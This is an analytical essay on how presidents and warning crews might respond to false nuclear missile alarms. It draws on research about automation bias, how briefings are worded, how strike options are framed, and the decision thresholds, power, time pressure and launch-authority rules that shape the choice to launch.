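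The public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, which hurt their accuracy. After advice from the algorithm, the public's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' forecasts.

The professionals seem to have preferred their own judgement. They treated human advice in much the same way as the algorithm's, so it would be misleading to call this algorithm aversion. This preference also affected the choices of ordinary participants in another experiment by Logg and colleagues. When choosing which estimate to base a bonus payment on, 88 percent chose an algorithm's over another person's, but only 66 percent chose an algorithm's over their own.

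This suggests that a leader's deference may depend on the question. A president has no independent opinion about whether a radar has tracked 200 missiles, and would probably accept what NORAD reports. But the president may have a firm opinion about whether Moscow would attack that week, and may hold to it against any adviser. This resistance would be useful during a false alarm in calm times, but not if the president already expected an attack.

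*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports similar observations from a workshop in which groups of analysts, former military advisers, technologists and others worked through a simulated crisis with AI inputs. Participants trusted the AI when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it didn't. This is weak evidence, because the organizers had asked everyone to look for bias and the report gives no counts. But it fits the experiments, and it means that a leader who overrules a machine may be rejecting an answer they dislike without having checked it.

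Officials can also fail to use good advice because it never reaches them. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about why US intelligence agencies had not systematically adopted crowd forecasting, which often beats traditional analysis. The interviewees cited bureaucratic politics, unfamiliarity with the method, and decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates. These habits formed in peacetime, when ignoring a forecast rarely has immediate consequences, so we can't infer from them how the same officials would respond to a missile warning with ten minutes to act.

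The best recent evidence on senior officers is a survey of their attitudes, which Lushenko (2026) conducted at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. The officers judged invented AI systems for strategic decisions, with varying features. They expressed more trust in systems that had non-lethal purposes, were more precise, kept some human control and were subject to international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

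The survey does contradict the claim that officers say they would defer to AI. But no officer in it had to spot a wrong answer, and someone can sincerely want human control and still accept a false track at three in the morning. The radiologists would probably have said that they checked every image. Lushenko also cites research on trust "by proxy," in which people trust an AI system because they have seen others rely on it. A president who knows nothing about warning software could come to trust it because NORAD's officers use it every day.

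### From cadets to presidents

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, "rather than elites working in the White House." That is a good reason to apply their results to warning crews but not directly to a president.

Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. In 143 of 162 comparisons, the two groups' responses did not differ significantly. This would suggest that experiments on the public are a reasonable guide to leaders.

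Guntermann and Lenz (2022) reproduced Kertzer's basic finding in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, but they doubted that it showed much. In the 139 comparisons they kept, the experiment had clearly affected the public in only 28 and elites in only 30. If an experiment affects neither group, the groups will look alike whatever their real differences. Elites differed significantly from the public in 43 percent of the comparisons where the public had responded, and in 63 percent of those where elites had responded.

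Those two percentages probably exaggerate the gap, because choosing cases with a strong response in one group tends to favor cases in which the groups differ. So it is unclear how well findings about the public apply to elites on questions like this. Heads of state are also a tiny and unusual part of any elite. They have spent years choosing which advisers to believe, and some research suggests that powerful people take less advice from anyone.

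Unequal access to the data is a more serious obstacle than differences between the people themselves. A cadet who doubted the AI could look at the wing tips again, and an officer at the Pentagon in November 1979 could look at the sensor data, so both could replace a general suspicion with a specific reason. A president can only ask an officer to look and then has to trust the answer.

The aircraft experiments suggest that this loss of evidence increases deference, and the prescribing and radiology results suggest that many people don't check even when they can. None of these results measures the effect for a president. The most relevant measured effect is the rise of about four points when one feature of an aircraft disappeared, and extrapolating from that to a person who sees no aircraft would be reckless.

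A better test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give one group the picture and the advice, and give a second group only a one-line verdict from someone in the first. They could then measure the effect of distance by comparing how often each group accepted a wrong answer. Former ministers and retired commanders could take part, even if sitting presidents would not.

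## How the briefing is worded and which options it offers

In an emergency, a president might hear something like a one-line verdict, but the US government has not published the script. Outsiders have to piece it together from the 1977 notification table, earlier alarms and people who knew the system.

### What the president would hear

*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gives the most detailed public account of the briefing. A military aide who is always near the president carries the "football," a satchel containing the nuclear war plans and a one-page graphic of the main strike options. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options and their consequences. In some high-threat situations this briefing may last only 30 seconds, and the president then has six minutes or less to "deliberate and decide." The ten-minute figure that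 Blair gave The Japan Times was an upper limit.

| Part of the call | Who probably speaks | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the attack | NORAD's commander | The 1977 table; the current wording is not public |
| Number of missiles and time to impact | NORAD or the Pentagon's command center | Inferred from earlier alarms, in which officers had these figures |
| Strike options and their consequences | Head of Strategic Command | Blair's account |
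| Advice | Any advisers who have joined | Blair's account and Senate testimony |
| Check of the president's identity code | Pentagon's command center | Blair's account |

In a Japan Times story, a journalist imagines an officer waking the president to report that Russia has just launched 100 ICBMs, which will arrive in 30 minutes or less. The imagined scene shows how complete such a message can sound with only a number and a time.

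A new president gets a calmer briefing on the system after taking office. According to Lewis in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the president learns at this briefing that nobody else has to approve a launch order and that nobody can countermand it if the alarm proves false. So a president should know about false alarms in general before hearing about a particular one.

Blair also reported that when North Korean and other missile activity set off emergency conferences over roughly the decade before 2018, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. He said that sometimes, in exercises or real incidents, none of them joined, which left the president alone on the call with the head of Strategic Command.

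Blair added that presidents had several times been told about an ambiguous threat while it was still developing. The calls may not have been Missile Attack Conferences, but if he was right, some recent presidents have had a little practice with uncertain warnings, which is an important qualification to the Cold War record.

### Does the call lean toward launch?

Officers call the pressure on a president to authorize retaliation quickly "jamming," and Blair wrote that it was still normal in nuclear exercises. Everyone in the chain of command works from checklists and expects the president to order a response. Staff in the Pentagon's command center listen to the discussion and begin preparing a launch order before the president has chosen an option.

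Blair quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that the military's planners "built a construct that powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch." The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes a milder remark by Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said the system was designed for "speed and decisiveness," not for debating the decision.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the record of a November 2017 hearing, contains the best public case for the opposing view. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, testified that the process includes "assessment, review, and consultation" and that nothing in it happens automatically. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said that consultation with senior advisers was automatic whether or not there was much time.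 The Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority* reports that all three witnesses said layers of safeguards already existed.

But the senators were mostly asking about a president who starts a nuclear war without good reason. When Senator Ron Johnson asked about an attack already under way, Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that "we were into a playbook, basically," which lawyers had vetted in advance. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, made the same distinction. He said many people can ask questions and slow things down when the president is the one who contacts the military. But there is very little time if the military wakes the president to warn of an attack, and Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever order the president gave.

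Kehler said he could imagine telling a president "Wait. Stop." even when time was short, but his examples of what might need resolving were mostly legal. The Congressional Research Service (2024) expects legal concerns to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. That helps protect against a reckless president, but a legal check is poorly suited to catching a false alarm, because an order to retaliate can look lawful to everyone on the line if they all believe the attack is real.

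Blair's argument is stronger for the situation that matters here because he described occasions when advisers were missing, while McKeon described how the call should work. Blair's evidence also has weaknesses, since he was campaigning to end launch on warning and Butler was describing an older system.

The call may also have improved. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the scripts had become "more conversational and less interrogative," that military aides were better prepared to help the president, and that training relied less on the scenario of a massive attack. They also disputed the idea that a warning leads straight to a launch. In their account, a president can go back and forth between asking what is happening and considering what to do, and launching is not the default. They recommended against any procedure that pressures a president to decide.

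A friendlier script would help with the tone, but it would not tell the president what lay behind the rating.

### What a single rating leaves out

Two warnings can deserve the same rating for different reasons. NORAD might think there is an even chance that an attack is real because satellites have detected launches, but the missiles have not yet risen high enough for radar to detect them. It might also think the chance is even when the satellite evidence is much stronger, but a working radar that should have detected the missiles has found nothing.

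Suppose, for example, that a radar detects 99 percent of real attacks and produces a matching false detection 1 percent of the time. In the first case, waiting for the radar will move the chance of an attack from 50 percent to either 99 percent or 1 percent. In the second, the satellites alone would have put the chance at 99 percent, and the radar has already lowered it to 50 percent by detecting nothing. Waiting for the same radar would add little, so the president would need a different check, such as a second radar or a test of the satellite data.

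A president who hears only "medium confidence" cannot tell whether better evidence is about to arrive.

A rating can also leave out a warning crew member's objection. A vague feeling that the display looks wrong may not be worth the president's time, but a specific objection could be, such as an officer noticing that every missile seems to have launched in the same second. It is not publicly clear whether a president would hear either. The senior officers may have rejected the objection for good reasons, but the president cannot judge those reasons without knowing that there was a disagreement.

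This is an inference from how the warning system works. No published experiment appears to have tested what leaders do when an attack warning includes a dissent.

### Words and numbers

People can also understand ratings such as "medium" and "high" differently. A president who would act at 95 percent but not at 60 needs to know which of these "high" means. Numbers would make that clear, but officials have long worried that numbers look more scientific than they are and could make leaders overconfident.

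Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, using survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants read assessments that gave probabilities in either words or numbers, then judged proposed actions. Those who read numbers were *less* willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information.

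The professionals also estimated probabilities themselves, and having to give a number made them more overconfident, particularly those whose estimates were worst. In a missile warning, the NORAD commander would make the estimate and the president would read it, so a numerical rating might make the president more careful but worsen the commander's judgement. The researchers thought training could correct the overconfidence, but officers cannot practice on real nuclear attacks.

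None of these decisions was a response to an attack warning, so the main result may not apply to one. A president on the emergency call could see launching as the risky action, or could think it riskier to wait and lose the ICBMs. Numbers might make a president less willing to launch in the first case but have no effect in the second. Being more interested in further information also helps only if someone can supply it within minutes.

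Officers would be more honest if they gave a range instead of a single figure. If they say "between 40 and 80 percent, and we will know more at 3:15," the president learns how unsure they are and when that may change.

### How the list of options affects the choice

Once the head of Strategic Command begins describing strike options, the discussion has moved from whether the attack is real to how to respond. A president can still refuse to choose, but may not think of refusing if every option listed is a strike.

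Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, tested how the listed options affect the decision to launch, working with Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and others. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, some participants in a survey experiment were offered only nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also had an option labelled "Don't launch." More people declined to launch when that option was listed, including some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concluded that these people did not want to launch but, without the listed option, would have lacked the "presence of mind" to ask for it.

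Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente describe the result more strongly in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, saying that most people chose some form of retaliation when they weren't given the explicit option. The word "retaliation" suggests that participants were responding to an attack, which would make this the most relevant of the experiments on wording and options. But the study was still an unpublished manuscript in early 2026, and neither account gives a sample size or percentages, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some participants may also have thought that the survey required them to choose a strike. A president isn't required to choose one, but could feel required to on a hurried call.

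A larger published experiment, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 2,957 American adults online to test the effect of adding another strike to the list. One of the researchers, Daniel Post, had been a nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command.

Participants read an invented news story in which Iran had sunk an American aircraft carrier and the United States had invaded. The United States was going to win the ground war, but many more American troops might die first. The president was considering a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad to end the war sooner. Half of the participants read that the strike would kill about 100,000 civilians, and the other half read that it would kill 2 million. Everyone chose between the strike they had read about and continuing the ground war. Later they chose again among three options: the ground war, the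 strike that would kill about 100,000 civilians, and the strike that would kill 2 million.

| Strike offered first | Chose it over the ground war | Chose either strike from the full list | Of these, the smaller strike | Of these, the larger strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

(The last two columns are percentages of all participants in the row.)

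Adding the less destructive strike raised overall support for using nuclear weapons by more than 12 percentage points, while adding the more destructive one barely changed it. One participant wrote that 100,000 deaths seemed so much better than 2 million that "it's kind of like a bargain."

Scientific American, which reported the work before publication, called this the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes an existing one look attractive. The published article rejects that explanation for the main result. Only the group that began with the smaller strike could have shown a decoy effect, and its support hardly changed.

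Some of the 12-point rise may not reflect bias, since a person can consistently reject a strike that kills 2 million people and accept one that kills 100,000. Comparing the two rows gives better evidence that presentation matters. Both groups ended with the same list of options, but 40.0 percent of those who began with the larger strike chose a strike, compared with 32.2 percent of those who began with the smaller one. With more than 1,200 people in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation. People who began with the smaller strike had already had a chance to reject it, and most who did kept to their answer. For those who began with the larger strike, the smaller one was an improvement. An adviser who opens with the most destructive plan could therefore unintentionally make the next one easier to accept.

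Support for the smaller strike also depended on the losses in the story. It was 13.8 percent when the story gave no figure for American deaths and 50 percent when it predicted 40,000. This suggests that a briefing could influence a president through the casualties it mentions as well as the options it lists.

Participants in the experiment were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, not responding to an attack warning. They knew what was happening in the war and had no six-minute deadline. The experiment supports the general claim that the order and range of options affect nuclear choices, but it can't show whether a president would believe a false alarm.

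Weiner wants "don't launch" to have the same visual and spoken prominence as the strike options. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente would also list "pause and verify," which is probably more useful in a false alarm. A president who believes missiles are coming may think it irresponsible to do nothing, but could readily agree to wait three minutes for radar data. "Pause and verify" is also close to the option Podvig wanted on the crews' checklists.

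### The same warning in two versions

Suppose that satellites report a Russian launch at 3:00 in the morning, and that the president joins the call at 3:12. Both of these briefings are invented. The first is a bare verdict:

> It is 3:12. NORAD assesses with high confidence that about 100 missiles launched from Russia are heading for North America. The first will land at 3:30. We need your decision by 3:22. Your options are a limited strike, a strike on Russian nuclear forces, or a full strike.

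The second describes the same situation:

> It is 3:12. NORAD assesses with high confidence that about 100 missiles launched from Russia are heading for North America. The first would land at 3:30. That assessment is based on the satellites and on intelligence from this week. The Greenland radar is working but has not detected the missiles, which it should have done two minutes ago. The Alaska radar should detect them by 3:15. The satellite software was updated yesterday. One of the officers on watch thinks this is a software fault; the others disagree. You can wait for the Alaska radar and still decide by 3:22. You can decline to launch; the submarines could still fire later. Or you can order a limited strike, a strike on Russian nuclear forces, or a full strike.

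After the first version, about the only question a president can ask about the evidence is "Are you sure?" The honest answer may be yes. The second version gives the president several better questions:

- What would the rating be without this week's intelligence?
- Does any command post receive satellite data that has not gone through the new software?
- What did the officer who disagrees actually see?
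- Has the Greenland radar tracked anything else tonight?

Asking these questions takes no technical training, and somebody on the call could answer at least some of them within a minute or two. The president could also set a condition in advance, such as not launching unless the Alaska radar confirms the missiles, which is easier to do at 3:12 than at 3:21.

The second version is not neutral either. It mentions waiting before it mentions any strike, which could favor delay if the order of options matters. It also changes both the evidence and the list of options. To find out which change mattered, researchers would need four versions, pairing each kind of evidence with each list. As with warning crews, a fair test would have to include real attacks as well as false alarms.

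### The cost of more detail

A president with ten minutes or less has no time for a detailed explanation of the radars. Chambers and colleagues name information overload as one possible cause of a bad decision, and recommend giving the president succinct information that puts the threat in context.

The extra sentences add about half a minute when read aloud. The bare version has 48 words and the longer one 125, so at 150 words a minute they take about 19 and 50 seconds. Half a minute is about a twentieth of ten minutes or a twelfth of six. That delay matters, but it is small if it stops the president from spending the remaining time on the wrong question.

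Collecting the information could take longer, because somebody has to know that the radar is working, that the software is new and that an officer disagrees. Officers should not delay a warning to look for every possible defect. They could report what the conference already knows and say plainly what nobody has checked.

A more serious objection is that reporting doubts could confuse the president, because nearly every warning involves some uncertainty. A president who hears about every minor fault could stop noticing the important ones, or could use a weak dissent to avoid a terrible decision. Chambers and colleagues describe the opposite mistake from a false launch, in which a president lacks confidence in a correct assessment and fails to act in time. The briefing should therefore include only doubts that could change the decision. For example, it should mention a radar that ought to have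 detected the missiles but hasn't, and leave out a routine fault in a sensor that contributed nothing to the warning.

A display could show which sensors had detected the missiles and which had not, so nobody would have to read out a list. In 2019, the Air Force was leading development of a *decision-support system* for the president. Chambers and colleagues wanted it to supplement the voice call and to show enough detail to reflect a complicated situation accurately. But the designers would have to decide what to leave off the screen long before anyone knew which details would matter, and those omissions would still hide some uncertainty from the president.

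## Rank, time pressure and the cost of being wrong

A crew member and a president may agree that an alarm has an even chance of being real and still have good reason to act differently. The crew member decides whether to pass the alarm on, and officers higher up can stop a false one, but nobody can stop missiles that the president has launched.

### How sure a leader needs to be

Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, sets out the four ways a warning can end. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The attack is real or it isn't, and the president launches at once or doesn't. Each outcome has a loss:

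| | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch now | R | F |
| Wait | R + M | 0 |

R is the damage from a real attack, which the country suffers whatever the president does. F is the loss from launching on a false alarm, including the deaths in the other country and the war that would probably follow. M is the added loss from waiting during a real attack, such as missiles destroyed in their silos. Waiting out a false alarm does almost no harm, and Winnefeld calls it "merely a close call."

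Let p be the probability that the attack is real. The expected loss of each choice is the loss in each case multiplied by the chance of that case:

- Launching: pR + (1 − p)F
- Waiting: pR + pM

Since pR appears in both, it cancels. Launching has the lower expected loss only when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

If a mistaken launch and a missed response are equally bad, F equals M and the president should launch only if the probability that the attack is real is above 50 percent. If a mistaken launch is ten times worse, the threshold is 10/11, or about 90.9 percent. In the earlier invented example of staff filters, an alarm that had passed three independent layers was real 90.7 percent of the time, just below that threshold.

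The formula no longer includes the size of the attack, because the people the attack would kill die in both rows of the table. The case for launching therefore depends on what the launch would save, though a president who hears that millions are about to die may feel that this alone demands a launch.

The same formula gives a crew member a much lower threshold for reporting a possible attack. Here F is the disturbance from a false alarm that someone higher up will probably catch, and M is the time the leader loses if the officer doesn't report a real attack. If M is 99 times F, the officer should report anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being real. This is why Strategic Air Command could sensibly start its bombers' engines at any indication of an attack.

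It also makes Petrov's decision look odd. He later remembered the odds of a real attack as even, and at those odds an officer should normally report that the attack may be real. Petrov could not know how his superiors would react, but if he feared they would launch because of his report, it made sense to report a false alarm, because his F was then nearly as large as theirs.

A low threshold for reporting alarms is safe only if the leader knows the crew is using one. Otherwise, a crew may pass on an alarm it doubts because the leader will decide what to do, and the leader may accept the alarm on the assumption that the crew has checked it.

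### What waiting would cost

M depends mainly on what would survive the attack. Submarines at sea could still fire hours later, so a country that has them may lose little more than its silo missiles by waiting. But someone has to be alive and able to reach them to give the order. Winnefeld warns that if an attack killed the president first, getting a valid decision from a successor would be very difficult.

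These figures are invented, with F set at 100:

| Situation | M | Launch only above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all the weapons are in silos and would be lost | 100 | 50% |
| Submarines survive and can receive orders | 10 | 91% |
| Submarines survive, but there is a 20% chance that nobody can order them to fire | 30 | 77% |

The third row sets the loss of all ability to respond at 100, so a 20 percent chance of it adds 20 to M. Better protection for successors and communications would therefore make a president more willing to wait, even if the warning system didn't change.

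Some people would set M at zero because retaliation brings nobody back. The threshold is then 100 percent, and a president should never launch on warning. One reply is that a quick launch might save lives by destroying weapons the enemy has held in reserve, if they were still there. The more common reply is that deterrence requires a credible threat to retaliate. That is a good reason to announce a policy in advance, but a weaker reason to carry it out during the call, because by then the enemy has either fired or not, and launching can at most discourage a second wave.

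The formula also leaves out the option to wait and decide later. If the president still has ten minutes, waiting three minutes for data from another radar loses almost nothing, so M for those three minutes is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100 percent. The lower figures apply only at the deadline, but a hurried president could easily use them at the start of the call.

No president is likely to do this arithmetic, and nobody can measure F or M, but the formula is useful for separating two reasons a leader might launch on a false alarm. The leader may believe the warning too readily, which is an error about p, or may judge the odds correctly but launch because anger or fear of blame has distorted F and M. Better evidence in the briefing helps with the first error but may do nothing for the second.

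### Powerful people and advice

Several experiments suggest that power makes people harder to persuade. In one of the four studies in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011), 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's estimates, which were in fact correct to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own.

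The researchers measured the *weight on advice*, how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the adviser's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The average was 0.19 for people who had written about having power, 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it, and 0.26 for the control group. The powerful group was also more confident in its first estimates, though those estimates were no more accurate.

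In another of the studies, 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities, using advice of varying quality from earlier participants. Those who had written about having power again gave the advice less weight (0.19 against 0.25). Their final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the others, but that difference fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

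See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about to start business school, along with their coworkers. Coworkers rated those who reported more power at work as less open to advice. The link was weak and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how good a leader coworkers considered the person.

An adviser's expertise may not overcome this resistance. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, found in four experiments that people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as well as novices. They traced this partly to confidence and partly to a feeling of competing with the adviser. Powerful participants who were led to feel cooperative toward their advisers gave experts more weight than novices.

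These experiments give less reason than they seem to for hoping that a president will question a false alarm. The people in them held on to an estimate they had already made. A president has no such estimate of the number of missiles in the air, so power would mainly strengthen whatever he or she already believed about Moscow's intentions.

A president might accept the alarm at once and then hear that a working radar has found nothing. That news amounts to advice to revise a first judgement, and the coin-jar result suggests that a powerful person would give it too little weight.

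Writing for two minutes about having power is very different from being president. The experiments support the direction of the effect in ordinary people, but we can't tell from them how large it is in someone who has held high office for years. The cooperation result may apply more directly, because a president who had rehearsed with the NORAD commander and thought of the commander as a teammate would probably trust the assessment more. That is desirable only when the assessment is right.

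### Whether responsibility makes people check

Leaders have more reason than anyone to fear a mistake, and this would seem to make them cautious. Research on automation partly supports this idea, but people in those experiments could be cautious by checking another instrument.

Skitka's *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA, describes how readily people follow a machine when little is at stake. Students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted. The students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and nearly a quarter followed it every time. They did this even though they underestimated how often the aid was right, guessing about 82 percent of the time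 when the true figure was 94.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested a remedy in *Accountability and automation bias*. They told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer of the events that the automated aid failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than the other participants did.

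*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Students made more mistakes with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time than with one that was right 80 percent, but only when they were not accountable for their performance.

Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on how they flew simulated flights, possibly because professionals already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often. This doesn't show that feeling accountable made them check, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

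A president would presumably feel more accountable than any of these people, but has no gauge to check. More responsibility may then only cause more distress, or a stronger wish to be able to say that the experts recommended the decision.

The blame a leader expects also matters. A leader who fears blame for starting a war will give more weight to F, while one who fears blame for ignoring a warning will give more weight to M. Domestic politics could strengthen the second fear, since a president who dismissed a real attack would have ignored the military's official judgement, while one who launched on a false alarm could cite that judgement in defence. This is an inference about incentives, as the experiments tested accountability for accuracy and did not compare the two kinds of blame.

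### Speed, anger and fear

Time pressure can change what people want to do as well as how well they check. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025), in *Shooting From the Hip*, asked 1,253 American adults to imagine leading the United States while a hostile country massed troops on a smaller neighbor's border. Participants could continue diplomacy or order airstrikes. The researchers asked half to choose within 15 seconds and made the rest think for at least 30. The hurried group took about 7 seconds on average and the other group about 43. In the hurried group, 28 percent chose airstrikes, compared with 21 percent in the other group.

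The experiment had no group without instructions about time, so the gap may come from haste making people more aggressive, from reflection making them less so, or from both. The opponent also had a weaker army and no nuclear weapons, which made force less dangerous than it would be against Russia. Participants didn't have to judge whether the troops were really there, so the experiment is evidence that hurried people lean toward force, but not that they believe warnings more readily. A president on a short call could do both.

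Rathbun and colleagues also analyzed 300 volumes of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War. Words related to intuition tended to appear in similar contexts to words related to deterrence. This finding extends the idea to officials, but only loosely, because most such documents come from people who had time to write.

Anger could push in the same direction. Daniel Post, Paul Slovic and Rose McDermott asked civilians and military personnel how they would feel after a significant military escalation against the United States, and reported the results in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs). In the military sample, 89 percent expected to feel high levels of anger and 29 percent high levels of fear, so at least 18 percent expected both. Earlier research found that angry people see less risk and take more of it,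 while frightened people see more risk and avoid it.

These were predictions about an imagined attack, and people often predict their feelings badly. A missile warning also differs from the imagined attack because a president has to believe the attack is real before getting angry about it. Anger therefore seems more likely to stop a president from reconsidering an alarm already accepted than to make the president accept a doubtful one. It would be most dangerous if a conventional war had already killed Americans, because the president would then be angry before the alarm.

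The effect of fear is harder to predict. Studies usually find that it makes people cautious, but during a missile warning both choices are frightening. A president afraid of starting a nuclear war will wait, while one afraid of losing the missiles, or of dying before giving an order, may think that launching is the cautious choice. The survey had no question about what people would be afraid of.

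### Would more people help?

Involving other people may not protect a leader from these errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) compared groups with individuals on three tendencies that can make people more aggressive: they value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary, read harmful acts as deliberate, and gamble to avoid a certain loss. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better.

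The second and third tendencies matter for missile warning. A group could mistake an accidental launch for a deliberate one, or could launch its own missiles because losing the silos seemed certain and a false alarm seemed only possible. Like layers of staff, members of a group can correct one another only if they make different mistakes.

Groups may also be slow to change their minds. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less after new information. In a false alarm, a leader needs above all to use new information. But the experiment tested judgments of an opponent's resolve, and a missing radar detection may be harder to explain away than a diplomatic signal.

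American policy gives the president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, the National Security Council set this policy in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. A recent poll found that 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with it.

Other countries have different arrangements, although experts interpret them differently. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) looks at whose consent an order formally needs. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) focuses more on whether the political system expects a collective decision.

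| Country | Wellerstein: who has to agree | Lewis and Tertrais: style of decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | President alone | Individual |
| Russia | Apparently two of three: president, defense minister, chief of the General Staff | Close to the American model |
| France | President and a senior military officer, on one reading | Close to the American model |
| Britain | Prime minister alone | Collective in practice |
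| Israel | Prime minister and another minister, on recent information | Collective |
| China | Heads of two committees, but one person leads both | Thought to be more collective, perhaps less so under Xi |

Most American proposals to limit the president's power to order a nuclear launch are meant to stop a reckless leader from starting a war. Wellerstein describes several that would require Congress to approve the *first* use of nuclear weapons. These would do little about false alarms. A launch on a false alarm is a first use, but nobody involved knows it, and a president who believes that missiles are coming would treat the launch as retaliation, which wouldn't need approval.

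A proposal by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would make the president get consent from the next two people in the line of succession before ordering the use of nuclear weapons. If nobody could reach them in time, the president would decide alone. This exception is meant to protect deterrence, but it would be most likely to apply during a missile warning in the middle of the night.

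Requiring a second leader to agree may add little protection against a false alarm. Suppose each of two leaders has a 50 percent chance of believing one. If they judge independently, both will believe it only 25 percent of the time. If they hear the same briefing and react the same way, the figure stays at 50 percent. Requiring both to agree also makes them more likely to reject a warning of a real attack. If each would correctly accept the warning 90 percent of the time and they judged independently, both would accept it only 81 percent of the time.

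One objection to requiring several people's consent for a nuclear launch is that it could weaken deterrence. An enemy might think that it could prevent retaliation by killing one of those people, or that a committee would fail to decide. Wellerstein takes this seriously but suggests that authority could revert to one person under conditions set in advance. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries see countries with collective decisions as less credible. Such evidence would be hard to find, since no country has had to respond to a nuclear missile attack, but the objection is no better supported. Lewis and Tertrais propose only that Congress require the president, if time allows, to consult at least the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, none of whom would have a veto.

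### An order the president can take back

Winnefeld would keep the president's authority but change what the president can order. Under "decide under attack," the president could respond to a warning with an order that takes effect a few hours later. Submarines, bombers that had already taken off and any surviving ICBMs would carry it out. If no warheads landed, the president would cancel it. If the attack was real and killed the president, the order would still take effect.

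This attacks both parts of the threshold. A false alarm becomes far less costly because the president can recall the order, and waiting becomes less costly because the order survives the president. Take the third row of the earlier table, where F is 100 and M is 30, and suppose that the alarm has an even chance of being real. Assume that the delayed order removes the danger of nobody being able to respond, which lowers M to 10, and that recall fails once in 1,000 times. Leaving out R, which is the same for every choice, the expected losses are:

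| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch now | 0.5 × 100 | 50 |
| Wait without giving an order | 0.5 × 30 | 15 |
| Give a delayed order | 0.5 × 0.001 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 | 5.05 |

With these numbers, the delayed order is better than waiting unless recall fails more than 20 percent of the time. For a weaker alarm, with only a 1 percent chance that the attack is real, recall can fail no more than 0.2 percent of the time. A president who thought the order was harmless and gave it for every doubtful alarm would be relying heavily on recall.

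Winnefeld thinks failure would require a false warning, a presidential order, and the loss of either the command system or the president with no successor at hand. He considers the odds of all this happening at once minuscule. His argument is convincing if the events are independent. But he also says that a cyberattack could cause a false warning, and the same attack might damage the communications needed for recall. A conventional war could also produce false alarms and destroy command posts in the same week.

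Critics of delay argue that a country that might leave its missiles in their silos invites an enemy to destroy them. Winnefeld answers that the president could still launch ICBMs at once. He also wants the policy to be public, because an enemy who knew about the delayed order would know that killing the president could not prevent retaliation. His answer is good for a country with submarines that an enemy can't find, but it would be much weaker for one whose forces might not survive a first strike. Wellerstein notes that arguments drawn from the American and Russian case may not suit India and Pakistan.

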